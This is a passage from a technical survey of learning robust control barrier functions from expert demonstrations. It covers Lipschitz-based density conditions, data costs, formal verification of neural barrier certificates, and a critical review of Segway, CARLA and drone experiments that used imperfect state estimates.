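Over this distance, $h$ can fall from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ without exceeding the slope $L_h$.

For the robot, let both margins be 0.05 and $L_h = 1$, so the buffer is 10 cm wide. Suppose the layer points are 8 cm apart and start 4 cm outside $D$, at 1.91 m and 4.09 m. The recordings at 2 m and 4 m are only 9 cm from the nearest layer point, so they are excluded. The recordings from 2.1 to 3.9 m remain. $h$ must then change sign between 1.95 and 2.05 m, and again between 3.95 and 4.05 m.

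For a machine with two or more state variables, a single straight run gives no safe set. The layer begins at a distance $\varepsilon$ to the side of the run, and a sample point lies at most $\varepsilon_N$ farther away. For the robot, these distances add up to at most 9 cm, so every recorded point falls within the buffer. Experts must therefore cover a region with several neighbouring runs.

### From sample points to whole regions

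The constraints hold at finitely many points, but the safety theorem needs them everywhere. Three propositions use the same argument to extend them from the sample points to all other points. If a function satisfies an inequality with some margin at a sample point, it still satisfies the inequality within a distance equal to the margin divided by the function's Lipschitz constant.

For the layer, the condition is

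$$\varepsilon_N < \frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{\mathrm{Lip}_h(z_j)} \quad \text{for every sample point } z_j,$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}_h(z_j)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$ in the ball of radius $\varepsilon_N$ around $z_j$. Any $x$ in $N$ has a sample point within $\varepsilon_N$, so

$$h(x) \le h(z_j) + \mathrm{Lip}_h(z_j)\,\varepsilon_N \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + \mathrm{Lip}_h(z_j)\,\varepsilon_N < 0 .$$

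Since $h$ is negative throughout the layer, $C$ lies inside $D$ and therefore inside $S$.

For the demonstrated states that remain after the buffer, the condition is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}}{\mathrm{Lip}_h(\hat x_i)} .$$

By the same reasoning, $h$ is at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}} - \mathrm{Lip}_h(\hat x_i)\,\varepsilon \ge 0$ throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each $\hat x_i$. $C$ contains all these balls, so it has a guaranteed minimum size. For the robot, $C$ contains everything from 2.05 to 3.95 m. Without this condition, the learned set could split into small, separate regions around the recordings.

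The proposition about the dynamics takes more work because the controller sees outputs, not states. Let $\bar\Delta_X$ be the largest estimation error bound, and let $\mathrm{Lip}_Y$ be the Lipschitz constant of the sensor map $Y$. Take any output $y$ from a state $x$ in $D$. Some estimated state $\hat x_i$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the true state behind that recording lies within $\bar\Delta_X$ of $\hat x_i$. The two true states are therefore at most $\varepsilon + \bar\Delta_X$ apart, and their outputs differ by at most

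$$\bar\varepsilon = \mathrm{Lip}_Y\,(\varepsilon + \bar\Delta_X) .$$

The condition is then

$$\bar\varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - \mathrm{Bnd}_Q(y_i,u_i)}{\mathrm{Lip}_Q(y_i,t_i,u_i)} .$$

$\mathrm{Lip}_Q$ limits how fast $Q$ changes with the output for a fixed time and input. $\mathrm{Bnd}_Q$ limits how much it changes over time, and is zero if the system does not depend on time. No finite data set can sample all future times, so the method needs such a bound. If the condition holds, the expert's input $u_i$ from the nearby recording also works for $y$:

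$$Q(y,t,u_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} - \mathrm{Lip}_Q\,\bar\varepsilon - \mathrm{Bnd}_Q \ge 0 .$$

Every output from $D$ therefore has a safe input. If the designer's bound $\overline{\mathrm{Lip}}_B$ is also at least the true Lipschitz constant, $h$ is an ROCBF.

The three conditions depend on the Lipschitz constants of the learned function, which are unknown before training, so the algorithm checks the conditions afterwards. If any condition fails, it changes the margins or other settings and trains again.

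### How much data does this take?

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so $\varepsilon$ may be at most 0.05. In the maximum norm, each sample point covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Covering a cube with sides of 1 takes 10 points along each axis, so $n$ state variables require $10^n$ points: 100 for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. At ten recordings a second, collecting these points would take about 28 hours for six variables and more than 3,000 years for twelve, even if no two recordings covered the same region. Halving the margin multiplies the number of points by $2^n$.

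This count does not depend on the number of pixels, because the net over the outputs is derived from the net over the states. Robey and colleagues also point out that experts stay in a small part of the state space, so the region to cover can be much smaller than the whole space. The exponential growth remains within that region, however.

Estimation error adds a problem that more data cannot solve. However dense the recordings, $\bar\varepsilon$ is at least $\mathrm{Lip}_Y\,\bar\Delta_X$, so for a system that does not depend on time,

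$$\gamma_{\text{dyn}} \ge \mathrm{Lip}_Q\,\mathrm{Lip}_Y\,\bar\Delta_X$$

must hold in any case. Take the robot with the uncertain floor and wheels, with $h = x - 1$ near the wall and $\alpha(r) = r$. Its sensor has an unknown constant offset of up to 0.2 m, and the estimator uses the reading as it is. Both Lipschitz constants are then 1, and $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ must be at least $\varepsilon + 0.2$. With a margin of only 0.05, no amount of data would satisfy the condition.

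The expert has to supply the extra margin by always driving more cautiously than the robust filter will later require. At an estimated 2 m from the wall, the filter allows an approach at 0.64 m/s, but the expert may approach at no more than 0.41 m/s with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m, or 0.45 m/s with unlimited data. In the driving experiment, where $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ was 0.01 and $\Delta_X$ was 0.5, the product $\mathrm{Lip}_Q\,\mathrm{Lip}_Y$ would have to be 0.02 or less even with unlimited data.

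For a camera, $Y$ is unknown, so an engineer can only estimate $\mathrm{Lip}_Y$, which bounds how fast the image changes with the state. One way is to compare pairs of images taken at nearby positions.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. $Q$ is largest when the expert's input moves the machine directly away from the layer, so the demonstrations should include recoveries near the edge of the region. A driver who never leaves the middle of the lane does not show how to return to it. Robey and colleagues add that strong actuators help because they let the expert steer the machine away from danger more easily.

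### When the problem is convex

The learning problem is convex if $\alpha$ is linear and $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions,

$$h(x) = \langle \phi(x), \theta\rangle ,$$

where the program chooses only the weights $\theta$, from a convex set. The constraints on the values of $h$ are then linear in $\theta$. In the constraint on $Q$, the modelled change of $h$ is also linear, and the margin for model error subtracts a norm of the gradient. A norm is convex, so subtracting it from the side that must be large keeps the set of permitted weights convex. A standard solver can then find the best weights for the chosen settings.

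Fixing the input to the expert's choice is important for keeping the problem convex. In 2020, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues extended the method to systems that also make sudden jumps, such as a walking robot whose foot hits the ground, in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*. They note that the expert's input may be worse than the best one, which makes the constraint conservative. If the inputs are limited to a ball of radius 1 and the model is exact, the best input raises $\dot h$ by $\|G^\top\nabla h\|_\star$, and the constraint can use this term instead of the expert's input. But the norm then has a plus sign, which in general makes the problem nonconvex.

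Random Fourier features are one choice for $\phi$. They are cosine waves with random directions and frequencies, and with enough of them a weighted sum can approximate a very wide class of functions. Robey and colleagues used 200 of them for a system with two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + (x_1^2+1)u_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + (x_2^2+1)u_2 .$$

The specification allowed all states with $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. The expert followed three circles around the origin with radii between 0.27 and 0.33, with 80 recordings on each. Additional runs led from the edges of the demonstrated ring towards these circles. The layer points were on circles with radii 0.1 and 0.5. The nets had $\varepsilon \approx 0.017$ and $\varepsilon_N \approx 0.033$. The margins were 0.1 for safe states, 0.3 for unsafe states and 0.01 for the dynamics.

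These numbers limit the Lipschitz constant of $h$ to 6 at the safe points and 9 at the layer points, and that of $Q$ to 0.6. The learned function passed all three tests. The tests were not quite a proof, because Robey and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each sample point as the local Lipschitz constant, and the slope can be steeper elsewhere in the surrounding ball.

The learned safe set is a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. In simulation, trajectories that started well outside the demonstrated region also moved into the ring, although the theorem does not cover them. The hole is an artefact of the method, since the origin is safe but the expert never went there.

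Robey and colleagues therefore propose an exception for a safe region that $C$ encloses. Any trajectory from this region to the forbidden states would have to enter $C$, and the filter would then keep it in $C$. The enclosed region therefore needs no points labelled unsafe, and the machine may start there.

### Neural networks

If $h$ is a neural network, the problem is not convex, and solvers cannot handle the constraints reliably. Lindemann and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties:

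$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda_s,\lambda_u,\lambda_d}\ \min_\theta\ \ \|\theta\|^2 &+ \lambda_s\sum_i \left[\gamma_{\text{safe}} - h(\hat x_i)\right]_+ + \lambda_u\sum_j \left[h(z_j) + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}\right]_+ \\
&+ \lambda_d\sum_i \left[\gamma_{\text{dyn}} - Q(y_i,t_i,u_i)\right]_+ .
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $[r]_+$ stands for $r$ if $r$ is positive and zero otherwise, so a constraint adds no penalty when it holds. The first sum again leaves out the states in the buffer. Training alternates between adjusting the network weights $\theta$ and raising the penalty weights $\lambda$, using gradient methods common in machine learning. The 2020 version used fixed penalty weights.

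Training can end with some constraints violated. If $h$ is 0.03 at a safe point where the margin should be 0.05, and the Lipschitz constant is 1, the proof covers a ball of radius 0.03 around that point instead of 0.05, which may leave gaps between neighbouring balls. Lindemann and colleagues state that satisfying every constraint and condition may not be possible, so they stop adjusting once the machine behaves satisfactorily in tests. A function obtained this way may work well, but the theorem does not certify it.

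Robey and colleagues trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to keep two simulated aircraft at least 0.5 units apart. The state has six variables, three for each aircraft. One data set came from a controller with a known barrier function, started from 400 random positions, and the other from people who steered both aircraft in a web-based simulator. For every starting position tested, the networks trained on each data set kept the aircraft apart, although the aircraft would have collided under their ordinary controller. An analytic barrier function let the aircraft pass closer to each other than the learned ones did. The density conditions would be hard to meet in six dimensions, and Robey and colleagues report checking them only for the planar system.

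Another difficulty is that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a simple upper bound. If a network has three matrices with norm 3, the bound is 27, even if the true constant is 1. With a margin of 0.05, the net for a unit square would then need 72,900 points instead of 100. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds for the network's constant, but $Q$ also contains the gradient of $h$. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except sampling for the gradient's Lipschitz constant.

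### Finding the boundary of the data

Sampling the layer is easy if $D$ is a box or a ring, but the region around real recordings has an irregular shape. Lindemann and colleagues therefore take the unsafe points from the demonstrations themselves, by labeling recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe and removing them from the safe points.

To find these states, the program lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of every recorded state. It then counts how many lists each state appears in, which is the number of its reverse nearest neighbours. States at the edge have neighbours on one side only and usually appear in fewer lists. The program labels a state as a boundary point if its count is at most a chosen threshold.

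For seven equally spaced points on a line with $k = 2$, the first point has the second and third as its nearest neighbours, but only the second has the first on its list. From left to right, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 1, the program picks out only the two end points.

The result is less certain in more dimensions. Points in a sparsely recorded stretch next to a dense one can also have low counts, because the dense points are each other's nearest neighbors. Such false boundary points make the safe set smaller but not less safe. A missing boundary point is more serious, because the layer must enclose $D$ completely, and $C$ could extend through a gap. Lindemann and colleagues suggest adding artificial points near the detected ones. They estimate $\varepsilon_N$ as the maximum or average distance from points to the nearest detected boundary point. This does not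 prove that the layer is closed, since an average in particular can hide a large gap.

The next steps, as described above, are to apply the buffer, train $h$, check the conditions and adjust the settings. A later paper, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), uses the demonstrations to infer which constraint the expert was respecting.

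### Checking a learned function afterwards

A designer can also train $h$ by any method and then prove that it is valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure for neural barrier certificates, which are trained on sample states and then formally verified over the whole state space. The Lipschitz argument can serve as the verification step, with a grid of test points instead of demonstrations, but the number of points again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

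Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead search for a counterexample, which is a state with $h(x) \ge 0$ that violates the barrier inequality or lies outside $S$. If the solver proves that no such state exists, $h$ is valid. If it finds one, the designer can add it to the training data and train again. For systems with sines or exponentials, the solver dReal works with a small numerical tolerance. Its proofs of validity are reliable, but a counterexample it reports may satisfy these conditions only to within that tolerance.

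These solvers work with the exact formula, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still describes heavy reliance on SMT solvers as an obstacle for deep networks, and adds that most verification methods assume full knowledge of the system.

Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, allow a more direct test. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and in each region $h$ is a linear function $\langle w, x\rangle + b$. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that $C$ is forward invariant under $\dot x = f(x)$ exactly when

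$$\langle w, f(x)\rangle \ge 0$$

at all boundary points of $C$, for every region that the boundary passes through. (Regions that it touches only at a corner do not count.) This is Nagumo's condition, applied region by region. It also covers the kinks between regions, where $h$ has no gradient.

Their program starts with one point where $h$ is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then moves from each region to its neighbours until it has traced the whole boundary. An earlier exact method also had to examine the intersections of regions, and there are $2^n - 1$ intersections when $n$ regions meet at a point.

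Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems and settled every case. Seven of the 24 were invalid, so successful training is weak evidence that a barrier function is correct. These are some of the results:

| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 seconds | valid |
| 2 | 96, 96 | 13 minutes | invalid |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours | valid |
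| 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours | invalid |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 6 minutes | valid |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours | invalid |

The proof that the program finds every region assumes that the boundary of $C$ is connected. The ring in the planar example has an inner and an outer boundary, so it would need a separate search for each. The test also applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. An ROCBF must be twice differentiable, so a ReLU network does not qualify.

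Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify networks with smooth neurons and a free input. Their program encloses every curved function between two straight lines. Between 0 and 1, for example, $\tanh$ lies above its chord and below its tangent at 0.5, and the two lines are at most 0.094 apart. Between 0 and 0.5, lines built the same way are at most 0.018 apart. The program passes these bounds from layer to layer to obtain linear bounds on $h$.

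Vertovec and colleagues extend this technique to the gradient of $h$, which the barrier inequality needs. They combine the result with linear bounds on the dynamics and use the best input within the machine's limits. The program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. If the bounds prove the inequality on a simplex, that simplex needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, $h$ is invalid. Otherwise the program cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and repeats the check with tighter bounds. Most cuts occur where $h$ or the barrier inequality is close to zero.

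The method verified two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on another network of that size and on one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The method verified these two in 25 and 145 seconds. The hardest of the six benchmarks took 36 minutes on an ordinary graphics card and required three million simplices. The systems are still small. One of the larger ones, a cart with a pole balanced on it, has four state variables.

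General-purpose network verifiers use a similar strategy, called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that they split either the set of inputs or a single neuron's active and inactive cases until the bounds prove or disprove the condition on every part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies one of the leading verifiers to barrier functions by treating the barrier condition as an inequality over a region of states. Graphics processors can check many parts of the region at once.

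*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates and checks them with SMT solvers or with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The paper introduces a benchmark of 105 problems, including high-dimensional systems and systems with limited inputs. In a separate test on 81 given certificates, the method verified 22 that the SMT solvers alone had left unresolved.

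Ren and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues both assume exact dynamics and an exactly known state. In principle, a similar check could cover an ROCBF. If $\Delta_X$ is constant and $\overline{\mathrm{Lip}}_B$ does not depend on the output, $Q$ depends on the output only through the estimate. A verifier could then test the condition for every estimate in an open region containing all points within $\Delta_X$ of $C$, without examining any images. This would avoid both $\mathrm{Lip}_Y$ and the lower limit on $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$. The estimation error would still make the condition harder to satisfy, because a safe input must also exist for estimates outside $C$, such as the robot's reading of 0.8 m. The verifier would also need bounds on the norms in $B$ and a proof that $\overline{\mathrm{Lip}}_B$ is large enough, and it would have to take $\Delta_X$ as given.

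## What have experiments with imperfect state estimates shown?

Most of the early tests used a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance while it drives. In May 2020, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* simulated one that had to stay within 0.5 m of a fixed point. Its controller used state estimates that an extended Kalman filter produced from noisy sensor data. A plain CBF filter kept the Segway in bounds at 40 updates a second, but failed at 20 and when commands took effect 30 ms late. A robust filter, which allowed for errors in the estimate and for the time between updates, kept it in bounds. The plain filter worked at 40 updates a second despite the Kalman filter's errors, so timing seems to have caused the failures, and the simulation is weak evidence about estimation error.

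### A simulated Segway with a wrong pitch angle

Later that year, Dean and colleagues tested their MR-CBFs with estimates that were wrong enough to matter. Their simulated Segway drove only straight ahead or back, and the filter had to limit how far it leaned. Write $\varphi$ for the pitch angle measured from the balance point, and let $b$ and $c$ be positive constants. The safe set consists of the states in which two functions are both non-negative:

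$$h_1 = b(c - \varphi) - \dot\varphi, \qquad h_2 = b(c + \varphi) + \dot\varphi .$$

This is the higher-order construction applied to the limits $\varphi \le c$ and $\varphi \ge -c$.

In the first test, the measured pitch was always 0.2 too low, which is about 11 degrees if the unit is radians. The filter therefore overestimated $h_1$ by $0.2b$ and enforced a limit of roughly $c + 0.2$ instead of $c$. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set with the plain filter but stayed inside it with the MR-CBF filter.

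The second test replaced this artificial error with the error of a learned estimator. A virtual camera at a fixed position captured 15 images of the Segway a second. Dean and colleagues trained the estimator on 800 images that covered a grid of positions and pitch angles. They used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new image and the training images. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recorded positions and angles, to imitate calibrating a camera with a simple sensor.

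The plain filter again let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with an assumed error bound of 0.2, kept it inside. The largest estimation error in the plain run was 0.183, so an error within the bound was enough to make the plain filter fail. In the robust run, the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem does not cover that run.

The Lipschitz constants are a second gap. Dean and colleagues computed the relevant functions on a grid around the balance point and took the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. This method can underestimate the true constant but never overestimate it. For $x^2$ between 0 and 2, the true constant is 4, but a grid with spacing 1 gives 3 and a grid with spacing 0.1 gives 3.9. That is close enough for most purposes, but the margin in the proof requires an upper bound.

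The pair of barrier functions also limits how much error the design can tolerate. Because $h_1 + h_2 = 2bc$ in every state, any input that raises one function lowers the other by the same amount. If the filter subtracts a margin $m$ from both conditions and $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$, adding the two conditions gives

$$2\gamma bc \ge 2m .$$

So no input can satisfy both when $m$ exceeds $\gamma bc$. A tighter limit on the lean leaves less room for estimation error, however strong the motors are.

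### A real Segway with a camera

Cosner and colleagues ran the first hardware test of MR-CBFs in 2021, on a modified Ninebot Segway that had to stay behind a line 2 m from the origin. To brake, a Segway must first lean back, which requires its wheels to roll briefly further forward. The team therefore used a backup controller that balances the Segway upright, with predictions that reached one second ahead.

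A camera unit on the Segway estimated its position by tracking its own motion through the surroundings. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed, pitch and pitch rate, and these measurements were accurate enough that the team added a margin only for the position. They set this margin at 0.4 m after comparing the position estimates with motion-capture measurements, which they treated as the truth. Outdoors they used the wheel encoders as the reference, because these had closely matched the motion-capture system in short trials.

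The Segway then drove towards the line at its top speed of 1 m/s. With the plain filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed on the safe side. The onboard computer solved the cone program, which had five variables and ten constraints, 250 times a second, so the extra computation was not an obstacle for a problem of this size.

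This is better evidence than the simulations in one respect, because the error came from an ordinary camera and was not designed to be harmful. But the paper reports only one scenario at one speed. MR-CBFs also assume that the dynamics are known exactly, which is never true of a real Segway, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the hardware. Some of the Lipschitz constants were again estimated as the largest slopes found by sampling, and Cosner and colleagues leave a method for determining them to future work.

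### Lane keeping in the CARLA simulator

Lindemann and colleagues tested ROCBFs, which also allow for model error, in CARLA, a driving simulator that produces realistic camera images. They used the learned function to steer a car so that it stayed on a path of waypoints, while CARLA's own controller handled the speed.

The simulator does not reveal its equations of motion, so the team had to identify a model. They estimated the equations for the speed $v$ from data:

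$$\dot v = -1.0954\,v - 0.007\,v^2 - 0.1521\,d + 3.7387, \qquad \dot d = 3.6\,v - 20 .$$

The variable $d$ belongs to the speed controller and accumulates the difference between the speed in km/h and the target of 20 km/h. For the steering they used a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel in the middle of the axle. Written relative to the path, it is

$$\dot c_e = v\sin\theta_e, \qquad \dot\theta_e = \frac{v}{2.51}\,u - \dot\theta_t ,$$

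where $c_e$ is the sideways distance from the path, $\theta_e$ the heading error and $\dot\theta_t$ the rate at which the path itself turns, which the controller receives while driving. The input $u$ is the tangent of the steering angle. With the angle itself as the input, the model would not be control-affine. Both model error bounds were 0.1.

The expert was a PID controller that had access to the exact state and steered according to the current deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The demonstrations came from a left turn on a training course. The team set $\alpha(r) = r$, margins of 0.05 for safe and unsafe states, and a margin of 0.01 for the dynamics. The boundary detection used 200 nearest neighbours, with a threshold that labelled 40% of the recorded states unsafe. The function $h$ was a neural network with two layers of 32 and 16 neurons, or about 700 adjustable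 parameters.

At each moment the controller applied the smallest steering input that satisfied the learned condition. There was no other steering controller, so lane keeping depended entirely on the barrier function. Such a controller lets the car drift until the condition forces it to turn, so one would expect it to stray further from the path than the expert.

The team's measure compares the two at their worst moments:

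$$\max_t |c_e^{\text{ROCBF}}(t)| - \max_t |c_e^{\text{expert}}(t)| .$$

They computed the measure for many starting distances and heading errors, always from a standstill, and plotted the results as coloured points. A value of 0.4 means the learned controller's greatest distance from the path was 0.4 m more than the expert's. Because the maximum includes the start, the measure can miss a failure to return to the path. If both cars start 1 m from the path, and the expert returns to it at once while the other car stays 1 m away for the whole run, the value is zero. The measure also doesn't record whether the car left its lane or the learned safe set $C$.

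The first version of the controller received the exact state, with $\Delta_X = 0$. The team tested it on the training course and on a test course where they had collected no data. One run on the test course ended in a collision, which they plotted at a default value of 2.5. They do not explain the collision, but estimation error cannot have caused it. The theorem rules out collisions when all its conditions hold, so at least one condition must have failed. For instance, the car may have started outside $C$, or the function may have been invalid for a bend unlike the one in the training data.

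In the second version, an 18-layer image network, ResNet18, estimated the sideways distance $c_e$ from reduced dashboard-camera images. The controller still received the exact speed, heading error and $d$. The bound was $\Delta_X = 0.5$ m. The gap between the learned controller and the expert grew with the camera. Lindemann and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the expert still had the exact state.

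For comparison, they trained a CBF with their 2020 method, which amounts to setting all three error bounds to zero, and drove the test course with it. They conclude from the two plots that the robust version is better, but give no averages or collision counts for either. Because the comparison changes all three bounds together, it can't separate the benefit of the margin for estimation error from that of the margins for model error.

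### The study and its own theorem

Lindemann and colleagues stopped tuning when the car drove satisfactorily, which the learning procedure allows. They say the difficulty of the control problem made it hard to satisfy all the constraints and density conditions, and they don't claim to have satisfied them all. Some of the published settings show how far the experiment was from meeting the conditions.

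One problem is that the model changes with time, because it includes the path's turning rate. For a fixed state and input, the density condition for the dynamics requires $Q$ to change by less than the margin of 0.01 over time. The turning rate is zero on a straight road and 0.28 radians per second for a car at 20 km/h on a bend with a radius of 20 m. Between the two, $Q$ changes by at least 0.28 times the slope of $h$ with respect to the heading error, so this slope would have to stay below 0.036. But steering affects $h$ only through the heading. At that slope, one unit of $u$ raises $\dot h$ by about 0.08, and the estimation margin alone offsets 0.05 of this. A function that met the condition would therefore leave the controller with almost no useful steering. The designer could instead treat the turning rate as a fifth state variable, but would then need more data.

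The recordings may also have been too similar. In the identified model, $v$ and $d$ do not depend on the steering, so all runs that start from a standstill pass through the same pairs of $v$ and $d$ values. If the training runs also started from a standstill, the data form a thin sheet in the four-dimensional state space, and the buffer would exclude every recording, as with a single straight run. This may matter little in practice, since a car that starts from rest never leaves the sheet, but the proof requires a region with some thickness.

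The team could not raise the estimation margin $\Delta_X$ enough to cover the larger errors farther from the path, because learning then became infeasible. The margin should depend only on the accuracy of the estimator, but here feasibility limited it.

The margin also contains an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $B$. During training, the team used the slopes of the two parts of $B$ at each recorded state. During testing they replaced these with $0.1 + 0.1|u|$, because this gave the best results. With $\Delta_X = 0.5$, the filter subtracted

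$$0.5\,(0.1 + 0.1|u|) = 0.05 + 0.05\,|u| .$$

In the 2021 version of the study, Lindemann and colleagues assumed an estimation error of $\Delta_X = 0.1$ and used a Lipschitz term of $1 + |u|$, so they subtracted $0.1 + 0.1|u|$ to account for the error. The later version assumes an error five times as large but subtracts half as much.

The study does not establish that 0.1 is an upper bound, and whether it is large enough depends on the network. Since $\alpha(r) = r$, the function $B$ contains $h$ itself. If no other term in $B$ varied with the sideways distance, a constant of 0.1 would be valid only if $h$ took at least 1 m to fall from 0.05 to −0.05, which is possible on a path with 2 m on either side. But the other terms also vary, and one of them multiplies the slope of $h$ by the speed of the car.

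Lindemann and colleagues defend the shortcuts of replacing constraints with penalties and searching over settings. They say both are common in machine learning when a problem is not convex, and they consider them necessary for realistic systems. They also report that these techniques performed well in their earlier work on systems with sudden jumps and could even outperform the expert.

This is a reasonable defence of the learning method, but it means that the evidence for the method must come from the driving results instead of the theorem. Those results show that a small network trained on one left turn can steer a simulated car from camera images, including on a course that was not used in training. The plots also suggest that the margins help. However, the results are not evidence that the car had the theorem's guarantee, and without collision counts they give little indication of how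 often it would fail.

### A test by other researchers

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* compared the ROCBF learning method with another method in four simulated tasks. The state and dynamics were known exactly, so the comparison tests how well the method learns $h$, not whether the margins work. Another network learned from states with correct safety labels. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of runs with a collision or other safety violation, and the second is the share that reached the goal.

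| Task | State variables | ROCBF method | Rival method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with velocity control | 2 | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The robot had to drive past a round obstacle. The ROCBF method found the obstacle correctly, and the robot never collided. But the method also classified part of the region that the expert had visited as unsafe, so the robot rarely reached its destination. For the pendulum, the boundary detection labelled states near the upright position as unsafe, although that position was the goal.

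Mislabelled safe states make a filter too cautious, but they do not explain the car's and the drone's collisions. With exact dynamics and an exact state, a valid barrier function would have prevented collisions from any start in its safe set $C$, apart from small errors due to the sampling interval. So either the learned functions were invalid or the car and the drone started outside $C$. The collision rates also varied widely, with a spread of 23 percentage points for the car and 25 for the drone.

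The comparison is somewhat unequal. Besides the demonstrations, the rival method uses the ordinary controller that the expert was correcting, and it simulates new runs to find which states the expert avoided. The ROCBF method uses only the demonstrations. Its results also depend on the two boundary-detection settings, which Lindemann and colleagues had tuned for their own car.

The drone's data also fell far short of the density conditions. The expert flew 60 times with at most 300 recorded states per flight, which gives no more than 18,000 points in six dimensions. All the flights began from nearly the same state. The starting height varied by 0.1 and the tilt by 0.05 in either direction, and the other four variables were identical. The recordings therefore form a narrow bundle, which leaves little or no room for a safe set.

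## What do other methods for estimated states offer instead?

The margins in an ROCBF are based on the assumption that a single measurement determines the state, which is untrue for many machines. They can also leave the filter with no solution even when a safe input exists.

### When one measurement does not fix the state

Neither a single rangefinder reading nor a single photograph reveals the car's speed. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) raises this objection against MR-CBFs, and it applies equally to ROCBFs. The paper designs the controller together with an observer, an estimator that predicts the state from the equations of motion and corrects the prediction with each measurement. If the wall is nearer than the observer predicted, the car was probably moving faster than estimated, so the observer raises its speed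 estimate.

Some observers are input-to-state stable. Their error never exceeds a bound $M(t)$, which consists of a part that fades as the observer recovers from its initial error and a constant part that depends on the disturbances. By the same test as for the starting state, the true state is safe whenever $h(\hat x) \ge L_h M(t)$, where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$. The filter can therefore control the estimate instead of the state. It requires

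$$\langle \nabla h(\hat x), \dot{\hat x}\rangle \ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(\hat x) - L_h M(t)\bigr) + L_h \dot M(t) .$$

Here $\dot{\hat x}$ is the rate of change of the observer's estimate, which the controller can compute exactly for any input. The condition needs no further margin for disturbances, because $M$ already contains their effect. The proof applies the ordinary barrier argument to $h(\hat x) - L_h M(t)$.

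For the robot that must stay 1 m from a wall, with $\alpha(r) = r$ and an error bound of $M(t) = 0.1 + 0.4e^{-2t}$ metres, the estimated distance must be at least 1.5 m at the start but only 1.1 m later. If the estimate starts at 2 m, it may initially shrink at up to 1.3 m/s. Of this, 0.8 m/s comes from the last term, because the error bound is shrinking at that rate. A faster observer therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

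Bounded-error observers guarantee only a set that contains the true state at every moment, and this set may have any shape and may grow. The filter then needs one input that satisfies a robust barrier inequality at every state in the set. Agrawal and Panagou compute a lower bound for the terms that don't contain the input, and upper and lower bounds for the effect of each input on $h$. For example, if the car's speed is known only to be between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, each m/s² of braking raises $\dot h$ by between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s, and the filter uses the lower value, 3.9.

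This filter is a quadratic program, and Agrawal and Panagou prove that its control law is Lipschitz continuous in the estimate. They assume that the inputs have no limits and that each input's effect has the same sign at every possible state. The second assumption fails for the car at an estimated 0.3 m/s with an error of up to 0.5 m/s, because the car might be rolling backwards. It also fails for a robot that could be on either side of a pillar.

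Their first simulation was of a point mass with only its position measured. An ordinary CBF filter let it leave the safe set, while both new filters kept it inside. Neither new filter was consistently less cautious than the other. They then simulated a drone moving in a vertical plane, with its position measured to within 5 cm and its pitch to within 5 degrees, but with no speed sensor. Disturbances could accelerate it by up to 2 m/s². The drone hit a round obstacle when using the ordinary filter, but avoided it when using the filter with the bounded-error observer.

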